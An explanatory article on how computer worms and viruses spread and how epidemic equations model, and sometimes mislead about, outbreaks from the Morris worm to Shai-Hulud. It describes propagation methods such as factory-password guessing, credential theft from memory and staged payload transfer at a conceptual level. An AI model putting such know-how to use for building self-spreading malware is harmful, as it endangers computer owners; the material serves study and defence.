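# How malware propagates, and where epidemic models of it mislead

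## What are computer worms and viruses, and why are they modelled as epidemics?

Malware is software that does things to a computer that its owner would not agree to, such as deleting files, stealing passwords or sending spam. Some malware stays where an attacker puts it. Self-replicating malware copies itself, and the copies make further copies, so one infected computer can lead to thousands without any more work by the author. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have described this growth with equations that epidemiologists developed for infectious disease. These short equations work well for some outbreaks, but they have also made some very bad predictions seem credible.

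### The basic terms

A computer virus is self-copying code that attaches to a file or program and spreads when someone opens or runs it. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. For example, a text document can carry a harmful macro, a small script stored inside the document. When a user opens the document, the macro copies itself into other documents, and it can then spread to colleagues who share drafts of a report.

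A worm copies itself from one machine to another and runs there without attaching to another program. Some worms can infect a computer over the network while nobody is using it, but many that travel by e-mail run only when somebody opens an attachment.

A botnet is a set of infected machines that an operator controls. Home cameras whose owners never changed the factory password are typical members, and the operator may use thousands of them to flood a website with requests until it stops responding. A worm can build a botnet, so the same outbreak may be called both a worm and a botnet.

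The remaining terms describe how malware gets into a device. Suppose a phone's photo viewer mishandles pictures saved in an unusual format. That mistake is a flaw, or vulnerability. An exploit uses the flaw to make the phone do what the attacker wants. Here it would be a doctored picture that makes the viewer run the attacker's commands. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, so exploits that depend on it stop working. The update that a phone offers to install overnight usually contains several patches. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has a patch ready, so installing every update on time does not protect the phone's owner from it.

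### Three models of an outbreak

Epidemiologists usually use compartmental models rather than following individual patients through an epidemic. These models sort hosts into a few states and give the rates at which hosts move between them. A single number represents the mechanics of transmission, whether a sneeze or a network connection. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, describe this simplification as the basis of most work on computer outbreaks. It allows a theory of disease to apply to software, because the equations require only that infected hosts produce more infected hosts and that the supply of uninfected ones runs down.

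The simplest epidemic model, called SI, has two states, susceptible and infected. No machine recovers, so the infection eventually reaches every susceptible machine. This is a fair approximation for a worm that finishes spreading before anyone has time to react.

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a cleaned machine gains no protection and can catch the same infection again. In the susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model, a machine that leaves the infected state can't be reinfected, because its owner has patched it or taken it off the network.

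Real outbreaks can mix SIS and SIR behaviour. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, existed only in the machine's memory. As Serazzi and Zanero point out, restarting a server therefore removed the worm but left the server open to reinfection, as in an SIS model, while installing the patch made the server immune, as in an SIR model. The right model for Code Red depended on what administrators did, which varied.

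The SIR model consists of three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

*S*, *I* and *R* are the numbers of susceptible, infected and removed machines, and *N* is their total, which stays fixed. The expression d*S*/d*t* means the rate at which *S* changes over time. The infection rate β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if every machine it reached were susceptible. Because only a share *S*/*N* of machines is susceptible, each infected machine infects β*S*/*N* others per day, and all *I* infected machines infect β*SI*/*N*. The removal rate γ (gamma) is the share of infected machines that owners patch or disconnect per day. A machine stays infected for 1/γ days on average, which is four days if γ is 0.25.

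The other two models need only small changes. In SI, γ is zero. In SIS, the γ*I* machines return to the susceptible pool, so d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N* + γ*I* and there is no third equation.

One infected machine in a nearly untouched population infects about β others per day for an average of 1/γ days. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number:

R0 = β/γ

This is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects while nearly all others are still susceptible. (The *R* stands for reproduction, not removed.) At the start of an outbreak, *S*/*N* is close to 1, so the second equation becomes d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − γ)*I*. If β is larger than γ, which is the same as R0 above 1, the number of infected machines grows, and it grows faster as *I* rises. If β is smaller than γ, the outbreak shrinks from the start. R0 is a ratio with no unit of time, so an infection that spreads over months can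 have the same R0 as one that spreads over minutes.

### A small example by hand

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 machines in an office network are infected, β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25 per day. R0 is then 2. On the first day, the infected machines cause 0.5 × 990 × 10 / 1,000 = 4.95 new infections and the staff remove 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 machines, so the infected total rises to 12.45. The totals include fractions because the equations deal in averages. On the second day, 985.05 machines are still susceptible, so there are about 6.13 new infections and 3.11 removals, and the infected total reaches 15.47.

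If the staff work faster, so that γ is 0.6, R0 falls to about 0.83. There are again 4.95 new infections on the first day, but the staff now remove 6 machines.

| Day | Infected, γ = 0.25 (R0 = 2) | Infected, γ = 0.6 (R0 ≈ 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 7.1 |

The two columns differ only in how quickly machines are cleaned up, which is enough to turn a growing outbreak into a dying one. Even the growing outbreak cannot keep growing, because each infection leaves fewer susceptible machines. The number of infected machines starts to fall once *S*/*N*, the fraction of machines still susceptible, drops below 1/R0, which is one half when R0 is 2.

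In an SIS outbreak, no machines become permanently protected, so the infection can settle at a steady level. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, simulated a population of 100 machines, calling β the "birth rate" and γ the "death rate". When the birth rate was five times the death rate, the infection climbed and then levelled off. Under the SIS equation, that level is 80 machines, because new infections and cures balance when a fifth of the population is susceptible. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached only a few machines and disappeared.

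These are statements about averages, and chance strongly affects an outbreak while it is small. White and colleagues note that a virus above the threshold can still die out before it spreads much. For example, if the owner of the only infected computer happens to wipe the disk on the first evening, the outbreak ends whatever the value of R0.

The product *SI* in the equations also implies what epidemiologists call homogeneous mixing, the strong assumption that every infected host is equally likely to reach every other host. White, in *Biologically-Inspired Design*, compares it to a population stuck in an elevator for several months, where anyone who sneezes is equally likely to infect anyone else. He thinks it is a decent model for influenza in a city but a poor one for people who exchange diskettes with a few co-workers.

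### How the idea reached computing

Epidemic models are much older than malware. Kermack and McKendrick laid the foundations of modern compartmental models in the early twentieth century (Ghosh and Kumar, 2026, *Internet malware propagation*).

By his own account, Cohen conceived the first virus on 3 November 1983 as an experiment for a weekly security seminar, and Len Adleman suggested the name. With the administrators' permission, Cohen ran five trials on a shared Unix computer. In each trial the virus gained full rights over the system in under an hour, and the quickest took less than five minutes. In his 1987 paper, Cohen argued that no program can perfectly tell whether another program is a virus. It was also the first paper to suggest, in passing, that the mathematics of infectious disease might describe how viruses spread. The same paper included evidence against homogeneous mixing,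 because Cohen had recorded who shared programs with whom and found that a small number of users accounted for most of the sharing. He wrote that protecting those users could slow a virus greatly.

Murray argued in 1988 for applying epidemiology to computer viruses, and Ghosh and Kumar credit both him and Cohen with the idea. Neither man worked out a full model. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM published one in 1991, in a paper that Serazzi and Zanero call the first complete application of mathematical models to the spread of computer viruses. Kephart and White took the SIS model and dropped its assumption of homogeneous mixing. They placed the computers on a directed graph, a network of points joined by arrows, in which an arrow from one computer to another means that the first can infect the second. They used arrows because software often moves mainly one way, as when a dealer supplies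 many customers who mostly send nothing back. In their model, the fewer connections each computer had, the more slowly an infection spread and the more likely it was to die out. This agreed with IBM's finding that real viruses were much rarer than the press supposed.

(Accounts of this work differ on one point. White later described the IBM models as ones in which cured machines become immune, whereas the 1995 paper he wrote with Kephart and Chess returns them to the uninfected pool, and later reviewers class the 1991 model as SIS.)

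Researchers have since added more states. Ghosh and Kumar use five, including one for devices that carry the malware but do not yet spread it. They take most of their default rates from earlier papers, assume the rest, and say the values are illustrative. Such a model can show how an outbreak would respond to faster patching under the stated assumptions, but it is not evidence that any actual outbreak had those rates.

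### Picture, description and forecast

People who compare malware with disease may be doing quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The comparison with disease is sometimes only an analogy. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, named the disruption caused by a worm on 2 November 1988 after the medical term for an infestation with parasitic worms. *Fighting Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997), an article in *Scientific American*, explains that a virus attaches itself to a host and uses the host's resources to copy itself. Such an analogy helps newcomers and can suggest ideas to engineers, but it contains no measurable claim, and an engineer who follows it too closely can produce a poor design.

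White's example from virus detection is a research group that copied the way the immune system produces huge numbers of random detectors and discards those that react to the body's own cells. He calculated that a strict version on a typical PC of the time would need nearly 100 billion detector strings, taking up about 400 gigabytes. A plain list of checksums, short numbers computed from each file, would reveal changed files using less than 4 megabytes. His version was stricter than the group's own, which allowed approximate matches and more misses, so the comparison somewhat overstates his case. That doesn't affect his underlying objection that files on a computer, unlike the proteins that mark the body's own cells, change all the time for harmless reasons.

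A second use is to describe an outbreak after it has ended. A researcher adjusts β and the other rates until the model's curve lies close to the recorded data, then checks how well the two match. A close match shows that the model is compatible with what happened, but it is weaker evidence that the model has the causes right, because several mechanisms can produce a similar S-shaped curve and every extra adjustable rate makes matching easier.

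Researchers still model very old outbreaks. Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *E-UDE*, combine a four-compartment model with a neural network, which learns what the equations leave out, and fit the result to records of Code Red and of Witty, a worm of 2004. Their typical error is about 66% lower than that of a classical equation. They also split the record by date, trained the model on one part and tested it on the other, which is a harder test than a plain fit. The correlation between prediction and data was 0.964. But the outbreak was a quarter of a century old and its course well known when they designed the model. One of the model's inputs is also a smoothed version of the scanning record, which nobody has for the days ahead during a live outbreak.

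Forecasting is the most demanding use of epidemic models, because the rates must be known before the outbreak provides the data to estimate them, and they must stay constant. In an early attempt that went badly, Peter Tippett asserted in 1991 that computer viruses would multiply exponentially, like bacteria in a dish, unless someone intervened, and he and others called for emergency action. According to White, no rigorous model supported the claim, and the viruses that did spread took up to a year to become worldwide problems. Press reports at the time described a doubling every two or three months. Solomon, in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, traced such figures to a curve drawn through two points, a guess at when a single copy of a single virus existed and an estimate of the present total. Doubling every two months for five years turns one copy into about a billion, far more than the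 number of personal computers then in use.

The Michelangelo virus caused a scare in 1992 because it would overwrite part of the hard disk of any infected PC started on 6 March. Predictions of the damage rose to hundreds of thousands of machines and then to millions. IBM's researchers, who had been counting actual incidents, expected the virus to destroy data on about as many machines as would have ordinary disk failures that day. There were few verified losses.

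The same researchers later made a correct forecast without using an epidemic equation. In 1994 they predicted that boot viruses, which hide in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, would keep increasing while viruses that infect program files would decline. They expected this because Windows 3.1 often failed to start on a machine with a file virus, which forced the owner to remove the virus, but Windows ran normally with most boot viruses. By the second quarter of 1995, boot viruses accounted for nearly 90% of incidents. White and colleagues then predicted that Windows 95 would make all existing viruses of the older DOS system less common, and two years later Kephart and colleagues reported a steep fall in boot viruses. By then, though, the most common virus in the world was Concept, a macro virus that had appeared late in 1995 and spread through Microsoft Word documents.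 The forecast had not mentioned macro viruses.

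## How does a worm get from one machine to the next?

In an epidemic model, the infection rate β stands for everything that happens between one infected machine and the next. Analysts can often identify those steps by taking a captured worm apart. Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, wrote an early and well-documented example, the worm of 2 November 1988. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how the program collected information about other computers and their users, broke in through software flaws, and copied itself across. Each copy then did the same. Later worms follow the same cycle but carry it out in very different ways.

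### The replication cycle

A worm spreads by repeating five steps: find a target, gain the ability to run code on it, transfer a copy, start the copy, and begin again. Any step can fail. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, described many such failures in the Morris worm, which their team at MIT helped reverse-engineer during the outbreak.

A worm needs an address to reach its next target. Some worms try addresses at random, and most of those attempts fail because no machine uses the address or because a firewall (a filter between networks) discards the attempt. The Morris worm mainly read addresses from files on the machine it had just infected, such as lists of computers that the machine trusted. To save time, it sometimes checked whether a target accepted remote logins and skipped the target if it did not. As a result, it missed some vulnerable computers that handled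 mail but refused logins. The check also left error messages in the logs of most systems, which investigators later used to determine when the earliest attacks had happened.

Next the worm has to run code on the target, either by using an exploit or a password, or by fooling a person into opening something. An exploit fails if the target has been patched, and it can fail if the target runs a slightly different version of the software. One of Morris's exploits attacked "finger", a service that gave out public information about a computer's users. It worked on VAX computers with one version of Unix but failed on Sun workstations, and Morris had not written a version for them.

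The copy then has to cross the network. An exploit often has room for only a few instructions, so many worms first send a small program that fetches the rest. Morris may have learned this by trial and error. Eichin and Rochlis report that Gene Myers, of the US National Computer Security Center, studied Cornell's mail logs and found tests of the attack from 19 October 1988 onwards. Myers believed that on 29 October the worm's author was trying to send its program files over a mail connection, which could not work because mail connections carried only plain text. On 2 November the worm instead sent a short program as text, which the analysts called a grappling hook. The target compiled and ran this program, which then fetched the rest of the worm. A transfer like this fails if a firewall blocks the second connection or the attacking machine goes offline before the transfer finishes.

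After a worm is copied to a new machine, it still has to run there. The grappling hook fetched two versions of the worm, one for VAX machines and one for Suns, and tried both without checking which kind of machine it was on. Neither version ran on any other kind of computer, but the attempt still used processing time.

Finally, the new copy has to keep running long enough to attack other machines. A worm is harder to notice if only one copy runs on each machine. The Morris worm checked for earlier copies, but the check often failed when several copies arrived within a few seconds or when the machine was slow. Even a copy that was set to quit finished a round of attacks first. Copies piled up, machines slowed down, and their owners looked for the cause. Eichin and Rochlis think the pile-up also made the worm spread faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies, because each copy tended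 to pick different targets. The SIR model doesn't capture this effect because it treats a machine with ten copies as one infected machine, with the same β as any other.

### Why blocking one step can stop a worm

A made-up example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a worm tries 1,000 addresses a day and one in 50 belongs to a machine in the population being modelled, which gives 20 contacts a day. On a susceptible machine, the attack works 80% of the time, the transfer works 75% of the time, and the copy starts 50% of the time. Then:

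β = 20 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 6 machines per day

Because the chances multiply, halving any one of them halves β, and reducing one to zero stops the spread completely.

The infection rates of separate routes into a machine add up instead. If the same worm also guesses passwords and infects another 4 machines a day that way, β is about 10 early in the outbreak, while the two routes rarely reach the same machine. If owners clean up half of the infected machines per day (γ = 0.5), R0 is 20. Closing the first route completely still leaves R0 at 8, so the outbreak continues.

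In 1988, many administrators shut down their mail service when they learned that the Morris worm was arriving by mail. Eichin and Rochlis judged this ineffective, because the worm had other ways in, and harmful, because repair instructions also travelled by mail. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. The warning reached one large MIT project just before 6 a.m. on 5 November, more than a day after programmers at Berkeley had published patches.

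Keith Bostic of Berkeley suggested renaming the compiler and the linker, the tools that turn program text into working software. This defence looked stranger but worked much better. The grappling hook needed both tools, so renaming them blocked it whichever way it had got in.

### Exposed network services

Many computers run services, such as mail or file sharing, that wait for other machines to connect. A contact on this route is a connection from an infected machine to such a service. A machine is susceptible if its service has a flaw that the worm can exploit and no firewall keeps the worm out.

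Morris's worm attacked two such services, finger and the mail program sendmail, and also used passwords and the trust between neighbouring machines. It was first sighted at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November and had infected thousands of computers by early the next morning, according to *Internet Computer Virus* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Reynolds writes that most were clean again within 48 to 72 hours.

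The usual figure for the outbreak, 6,000 computers or about a tenth of the Internet at the time, has a weak basis. GAO traced it to press accounts, in which an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines had been infected was reportedly applied to the whole network. Other sites had different mixes of machines, so there was no good reason to expect the same share everywhere. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. No organisation was responsible for counting, and GAO found no official estimate.

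WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, used the same route on a much larger Internet. It attacked the file-sharing service in Microsoft Windows, encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Its exploit came from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploits in April 2017, and attackers used them in two major worms within two months, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report calls exploits like this one "elite", meaning that they need no action by the user, run code with high privileges and work on widely used software.

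Microsoft had released a patch in March, so only machines whose owners had not installed it were susceptible. WannaCry looked for them both at random Internet addresses and on the infected machine's local network. Searching in both places can give a worm with one exploit two quite different contact rates. The local search was often far more productive, because an office network has many similar machines with no firewall between them.

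Two days after the outbreak began, Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. A day later, the White House reported more than 300,000 machines. These were round numbers for the press, and they describe an outbreak that a kill switch had cut short within hours.

### Messages that a person must open

Melissa, a macro virus that appeared on 26 March 1999, travelled by e-mail in a Word document. When a user opened the document and let the macro run, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Microsoft Outlook address book it could read, according to an advisory from CERT (1999), the emergency response team the US government founded after the Morris worm. If an entry was a mailing list, one message reached everyone on it.

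Melissa also marked each computer it had mailed itself from and did not mail itself from that computer again, so each machine's contacts came in a single burst. In the SIR model, cleaning a machine early prevents later infections, but cleaning a computer an hour after Melissa infected it did little to protect others because the messages had already gone out.

ILOVEYOU followed on 4 May 2000. The recipient got what looked like a love letter from somebody they knew, and running the attachment sent copies to everyone in their Outlook address book. Two weeks later, Jack Brock of GAO told a Senate subcommittee that it was both a virus and a worm, because it replaced files with copies of itself and also travelled through networks. According to his testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), it spread so much faster than Melissa because it wrote to the whole address book instead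 of the first 50 entries, and because it arrived during the working week, not at a weekend as Melissa had.

For an email worm, a contact is the delivery of a message, but the number of messages is a poor guide to the number of infections. The US Veterans Health Administration had received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages by 10 May, compared with 750,000 during the Melissa outbreak. The Departments of Commerce and Justice also received many messages, but few people there ran the attachment because staff had learned to be suspicious of unexpected mail. Susceptibility depends partly on the reader, and it can fall within hours as people hear about the worm. It can also rise again, as when attackers renamed the message "Joke" or "Mother's Day", which got it past filters that looked for the original title. The US Department of Defense identified at least 14 versions.

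The worm's spread also depended on mail software. Of the 20 federal agencies that GAO contacted, 7 escaped widespread infection, largely because they used a mail program other than Outlook. A Windows computer without Outlook could still lose files to ILOVEYOU if its user ran the attachment, but it could not email the worm to others. It would be infected but hardly infectious, and a model with a single infected state would count it the same as a machine that had just emailed the worm to 500 people.

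CERT's counts for both outbreaks came from reports that organisations sent in. For Melissa, CERT (1999) had first-hand reports of more than 300 organisations and more than 100,000 computers. For ILOVEYOU, according to Brock, CERT had received over 400 reports involving more than 420,000 computers by 6 p.m. on the first day. That is about 1,000 computers per report, so the total depends heavily on how carefully large organisations counted. Both totals also leave out anyone who did not report to CERT.

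### Guessed and stolen passwords

A worm with a valid password can log in like any user, without exploiting a software flaw. The Morris worm guessed passwords by trying the user's name, the name spelled backwards, and a built-in list of 432 words. It tested its guesses on the infected machine against a file of encrypted passwords that any program could read, so the failed guesses did not appear in the security logs. It then tried the correct passwords on other computers where the same person might have an account. GAO cites an earlier study of over 100 password files in which researchers guessed up to 30% of the passwords from the account name and a couple of variations.

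Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, spread through cameras, home routers and video recorders to build a botnet. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) describes how it spread. An infected device tried random Internet addresses, and wherever it found a login service it tried ten passwords from a list of 62 common factory settings. If one worked, the infected device reported the address and password to a server that the operators controlled. A separate program on the operators' machines then logged in, identified the kind of device and installed a suitable version of Mirai, so the spread depended on those machines staying online.

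Mirai disappeared from a device when the owner restarted it. But the factory password was still there, so Mirai could soon infect the device again, as in the SIS model.

Antonakakis and colleagues counted Mirai infections by watching several million unused Internet addresses. No legitimate traffic should go to such addresses, so a device that contacts them is probably scanning at random, and Mirai's scans had a recognisable signature. The researchers found about 65,000 infected devices in the first 20 hours and a peak of about 600,000 in November 2016. This count is much better than those for Morris or Melissa because it does not rely on victims noticing anything. The method works only for worms that scan at random, so it would miss an e-mail virus.

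NotPetya stole passwords instead of guessing them. It broke out on 27 June 2017, after attackers hid it in an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company, it searched the infected computer's memory for the login details of people who had recently used the machine, and tried them on neighbouring computers through Windows's remote administration tools. It also used the leaked NSA exploits on machines that hadn't been patched against them.

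If one unpatched computer had an administrator's login details in memory, NotPetya could use them to enter hundreds of fully patched ones. Whether a patched machine was susceptible therefore depended on who had recently logged in to the infected machine that contacted it. The SIR equations cannot represent this, because they treat a susceptible machine as susceptible to every infected machine.

Microsoft said within days that NotPetya had affected fewer than 20,000 machines. But the chairman of the shipping company Maersk later said that his company alone had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Some of those reinstallations were probably precautionary, and Microsoft could count only the machines that sent it data. Even so, the gap is so wide that the number of machines NotPetya infected is very uncertain.

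### Removable drives

Malware on a USB drive can reach a computer with no network connection. Conficker, a Windows worm that researchers first detected in November 2008, is the best-known worm to combine this route with others. The first version spread only through a flaw in a Windows network service. Microsoft had patched that flaw on 23 October, but an estimated 30% of Windows PCs still lacked the patch the following January. The second version, from late December, also guessed passwords on shared folders and copied itself to any drive someone plugged in. The copy came with a small file that used AutoRun, a Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a disc or drive.

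A contact on this route requires somebody to plug a drive into an infected computer and then plug the same drive into another one. The second computer is susceptible if AutoRun starts the copy of the worm on the drive and no antivirus program stops it. The patch for the network flaw doesn't prevent this, so a computer could be immune to Conficker over the network and still catch it from a drive. A minute or several months may pass between the two actions, so a drive in somebody's desk can bring the worm back after staff have cleaned every computer in the building. Manchester City Council in England banned USB drives after an infection in February 2009 because it believed a drive had brought the worm in.

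Conficker also handled reinfection better than the Morris worm had. From the second version on, after infecting a computer, it patched the network flaw in the computer's memory but still let newer versions of itself through, so its creators could use the flaw to update machines they already controlled.

Estimates of the number of computers infected with Conficker in January 2009 range from about 9 million to 15 million. The lower figure came from F-Secure, a Finnish security company. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses every day for updates, and F-Secure registered some of those addresses and recorded which machines connected. Microsoft's security products were detecting the worm on about 1.7 million machines between mid-2010 and mid-2011. None of these totals distinguishes computers infected through a drive from those infected over a network, so they can't show how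 much drives contributed to the spread.

### Software packages

Programmers build most software partly from packages, pieces of ready-made code that other people publish. npm is the main public collection of packages for the JavaScript language. A package often depends on dozens of others, which the programmer's computer downloads automatically. A package may also run a script during installation.

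In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and published what it found on the code-sharing site GitHub. If it found a key that allowed the developer to publish on npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and released them as new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions ran the worm too. Like a virus, it attached itself to other people's software, but it didn't need anyone to pass the infected package on by hand.

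For this worm, a contact is the installation of a package. Many installations happen without a person present, because companies' automated systems rebuild software several times a day and may fetch the newest version of each package every time. A team that had fixed its packages at older versions would not have downloaded the worm. A computer could pass the worm on only if it also held a key for publishing packages. Most people who use npm packages have never published one, so the worm could steal their passwords but not spread through them. A developer with fifty popular packages could expose a huge number of other computers.

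On 23 September 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. In a second wave in late November, the worm ran before the installation had finished. Wiz, a cloud security company, found more than 25,000 GitHub repositories connected with this wave, belonging to about 350 users. Neither figure can serve as the number of infected machines in an epidemic model, because a package may have infected nobody or thousands of developers before npm removed it, and one infected computer could create many repositories.

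npm's operators could delete an infected version from the one place where everybody downloads it. That stops new contacts through the version almost immediately, including contacts with people who have never heard of the worm. Nobody has a comparable switch for USB drives.

### Contact and susceptibility compared

An epidemic model can use any of these contacts, as long as β is measured for that route and stays reasonably constant. A single β is less reliable when it has to cover several routes. A scanning worm may try many addresses in a second, while a USB drive may move to another computer once a week. If Conficker gets into an office that blocks connections between its computers, it can still spread by USB drive but not over the network, so a β measured elsewhere would be wrong by a large factor. The table lists what counts as a contact separately from what sets the pace of contacts,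 which differs by route.

| Route | Contact | What sets the pace | What makes a target susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service (Morris, WannaCry) | A connection to the service | Speed of the machine and network; share of addresses in use | An unpatched flaw in a service that the worm can reach |
| Message (Melissa, ILOVEYOU) | Delivery of an e-mail | Size of address books; when people read their mail | A reader who opens the attachment; Outlook, if the message is to travel further |
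| Guessed password (Mirai) | A login attempt | Speed of scanning; number of passwords tried | A factory password that nobody has changed |
| Stolen password (NotPetya) | A login with somebody's real details | Whose details are in the infected machine's memory | An account that those details open, even on a patched machine |
| Removable drive (Conficker) | One drive plugged into two computers | How often people carry drives around | AutoRun switched on and no antivirus program that recognises the worm |
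| Software package (Shai-Hulud) | Installation of an infected version | How often developers and automated systems install updates | Acceptance of the new version; a publishing key, if the worm is to travel further |

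## Which outbreaks do epidemic models describe well?

Epidemic models have accurately described worms that pick their targets at random from all Internet addresses, above all Code Red in 2001 and the first minute of Slammer in 2003. Homogeneous mixing is close to the truth for these worms, because they are as likely to probe a server on another continent as one in the next room. It is a poor assumption for people who swap disks with a few colleagues. Other outbreaks have matched the models less closely, or only after researchers added so many adjustable rates that a close match proves little.

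### The equation for random probing

The standard Internet address in 2001 had 32 binary digits, which allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose *N* machines have the flaw that a worm exploits, and each infected machine sends *s* probes per hour, each to a random address. Let *a* be the share of the *N* vulnerable machines already infected.

A single probe finds a vulnerable and still uninfected machine with probability *N*(1 − *a*)/2^32. One infected machine therefore infects *sN*(1 − *a*)/2^32 others per hour. The constant part of this expression gets its own letter:

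K = sN/2^32

*K* is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when *a* is close to zero. It is the same quantity as β in the SI model. Together, the *Na* infected machines infect *Na* × *K*(1 − *a*) others per hour, and dividing by *N* gives the growth of the infected share:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) applied this equation to Code Red and called it the Random Constant Spread model. They assumed that every infected machine probes at the same rate, that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, and that infecting a machine twice has no extra effect.

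To solve the equation, put everything that contains *a* on one side, which gives d*a*/[*a*(1 − *a*)] = *K* d*t*. The fraction on the left equals 1/*a* + 1/(1 − *a*), so integrating gives ln *a* − ln(1 − *a*) = *Kt* plus a constant. If the constant is written as −*KT*, the result is:

a/(1 − a) = e^(K(t − T))

a = 1/(1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

*T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The ratio of infected to uninfected machines grows exponentially throughout the outbreak, but the infected share doesn't, because it can't exceed 1. The next table uses Code Red's values, *K* = 1.8 per hour and *N* = 359,000.

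| Hours before or after *T* | Share infected | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.07% | 270 |
| −3 | 0.45% | 1,600 |
| −2 | 2.7% | 9,500 |
| −1 | 14% | 51,000 |
| 0 | 50% | 180,000 |
| +1 | 86% | 308,000 |
| +2 | 97% | 349,000 |
| +3 | 99.6% | 357,000 |

In the early hours, nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so the number of infected machines grows about sixfold per hour. Growth is fastest at *T*, when the worm infects *KN*/4 machines per hour. After that, more and more probes reach machines that already have the worm, and the S-shaped curve flattens. A larger *K* shortens the time the curve covers without changing its shape.

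The long, flat start can mislead observers. With these values, a worm that starts on one machine takes about five hours to infect the first 9,500 and only four more to infect nearly all of the other 349,500.

### Code Red

The first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, did not probe at random. Its random number generator always started from the same values, so every copy worked through the same hundred lists of addresses and kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. The number of infected machines grew linearly and stayed small. A second version with a repaired generator began to spread on 19 July at about 10:00 UTC. It infected some 359,000 hosts before midnight UTC, when it stopped as its author had programmed it to.

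Staniford and colleagues had hourly counts of the probes that reached one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service in the US. They fitted the curve to these counts and got *K* = 1.8 per hour, with *T* at 11.9 hours after midnight Central time (16:54 UTC). They called the fit a reasonable first approximation but did not quantify the error. The value of *K* can still be tested, because it implies several quantities that others measured or calculated independently.

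| Quantity | Calculated from *K* = 1.8 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start, if the outbreak began on one machine | 9:48 UTC | About 10:00 UTC |
| Probes per machine per second | 6.0 | 4.7 or somewhat more |
| Doubling time early on | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Peak number of new infections per minute | 2,700 | Just over 2,000 |

Rearranging the definition of *K* gives a probe rate of 1.8 × 2^32 / 359,000, or about 21,500 probes per hour (6.0 per second). The worm's code provides a check on this rate. According to *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002), each copy ran 99 threads (tasks running side by side), which each probed one address at a time and waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. If every probe went unanswered, a machine would send 99/21 = 4.7 probes per second. Some machines refuse a connection at once, which frees the thread early,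 so a true rate near 6 is plausible.

The number of probes at the Chemical Abstracts Service agrees less well. The fitted curve levels off at 510,000 probes per hour on a network that covers 1/65,536 of all addresses, which would mean about 26 probes per second from each of the 359,000 machines. Repeated requests may explain much of this high rate. Windows normally sends an unanswered connection request three times, so a monitor that logs every request would count one probe as three. Overcounting by a constant factor doesn't affect *K*, because it scales the whole curve without changing its relative growth rate.

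The doubling time is ln 2/*K*, or 23 minutes. Researchers who monitored a much larger block of addresses put it at 37 minutes, which corresponds to a *K* of only 1.1. They also recorded a peak of just over 2,000 new hosts per minute, which corresponds to a *K* of about 1.3. But with a *K* of 1.1, the worm could have reached its halfway point when it did only if about 150 machines were infected at 10:00. The simplest explanation is that Code Red grew quickly at first and then more slowly than the equation allows, so the best value of *K* depends on which part of the curve a researcher fits.

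### How researchers count infections

The data behind these fits are indirect, because nobody can inspect every machine on the Internet. For a worm that probes at random, researchers usually watch a block of unused addresses, as they did for Mirai.

At 6 probes per second, a machine infected with Code Red takes about three hours on average to hit a watched block of 65,536 addresses, but only 43 seconds to hit one that holds 1/256 of the address space. A count of the different machines seen so far by a small block therefore lags hours behind the outbreak. The total number of probes rises as soon as more machines are infected, so Staniford and colleagues used that instead.

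A count of every machine seen so far also differs from a count of the machines infected at a given time. Zou and colleagues point out that more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 hosts that sent Code Red probes on 19 July stopped sending them before midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop. A running total doesn't show this because it never goes down.

Counting IP addresses can also misstate the number of infected machines. An office may connect 200 infected computers to the Internet through one shared address, making them look like a single infection. An infected home computer may get a new address from its provider every day and look like thirty infections in a month. Conficker is an extreme case. Defenders took over domains that it checked for updates and pointed them to their own server, known as a sinkhole. Märtens, Asghari and colleagues report in *A Time-dependent SIS-model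 for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* that the sinkhole logged over 178 million different addresses between February 2009 and September 2014, although one well-known estimate of Conficker's peak was about 9 million machines.

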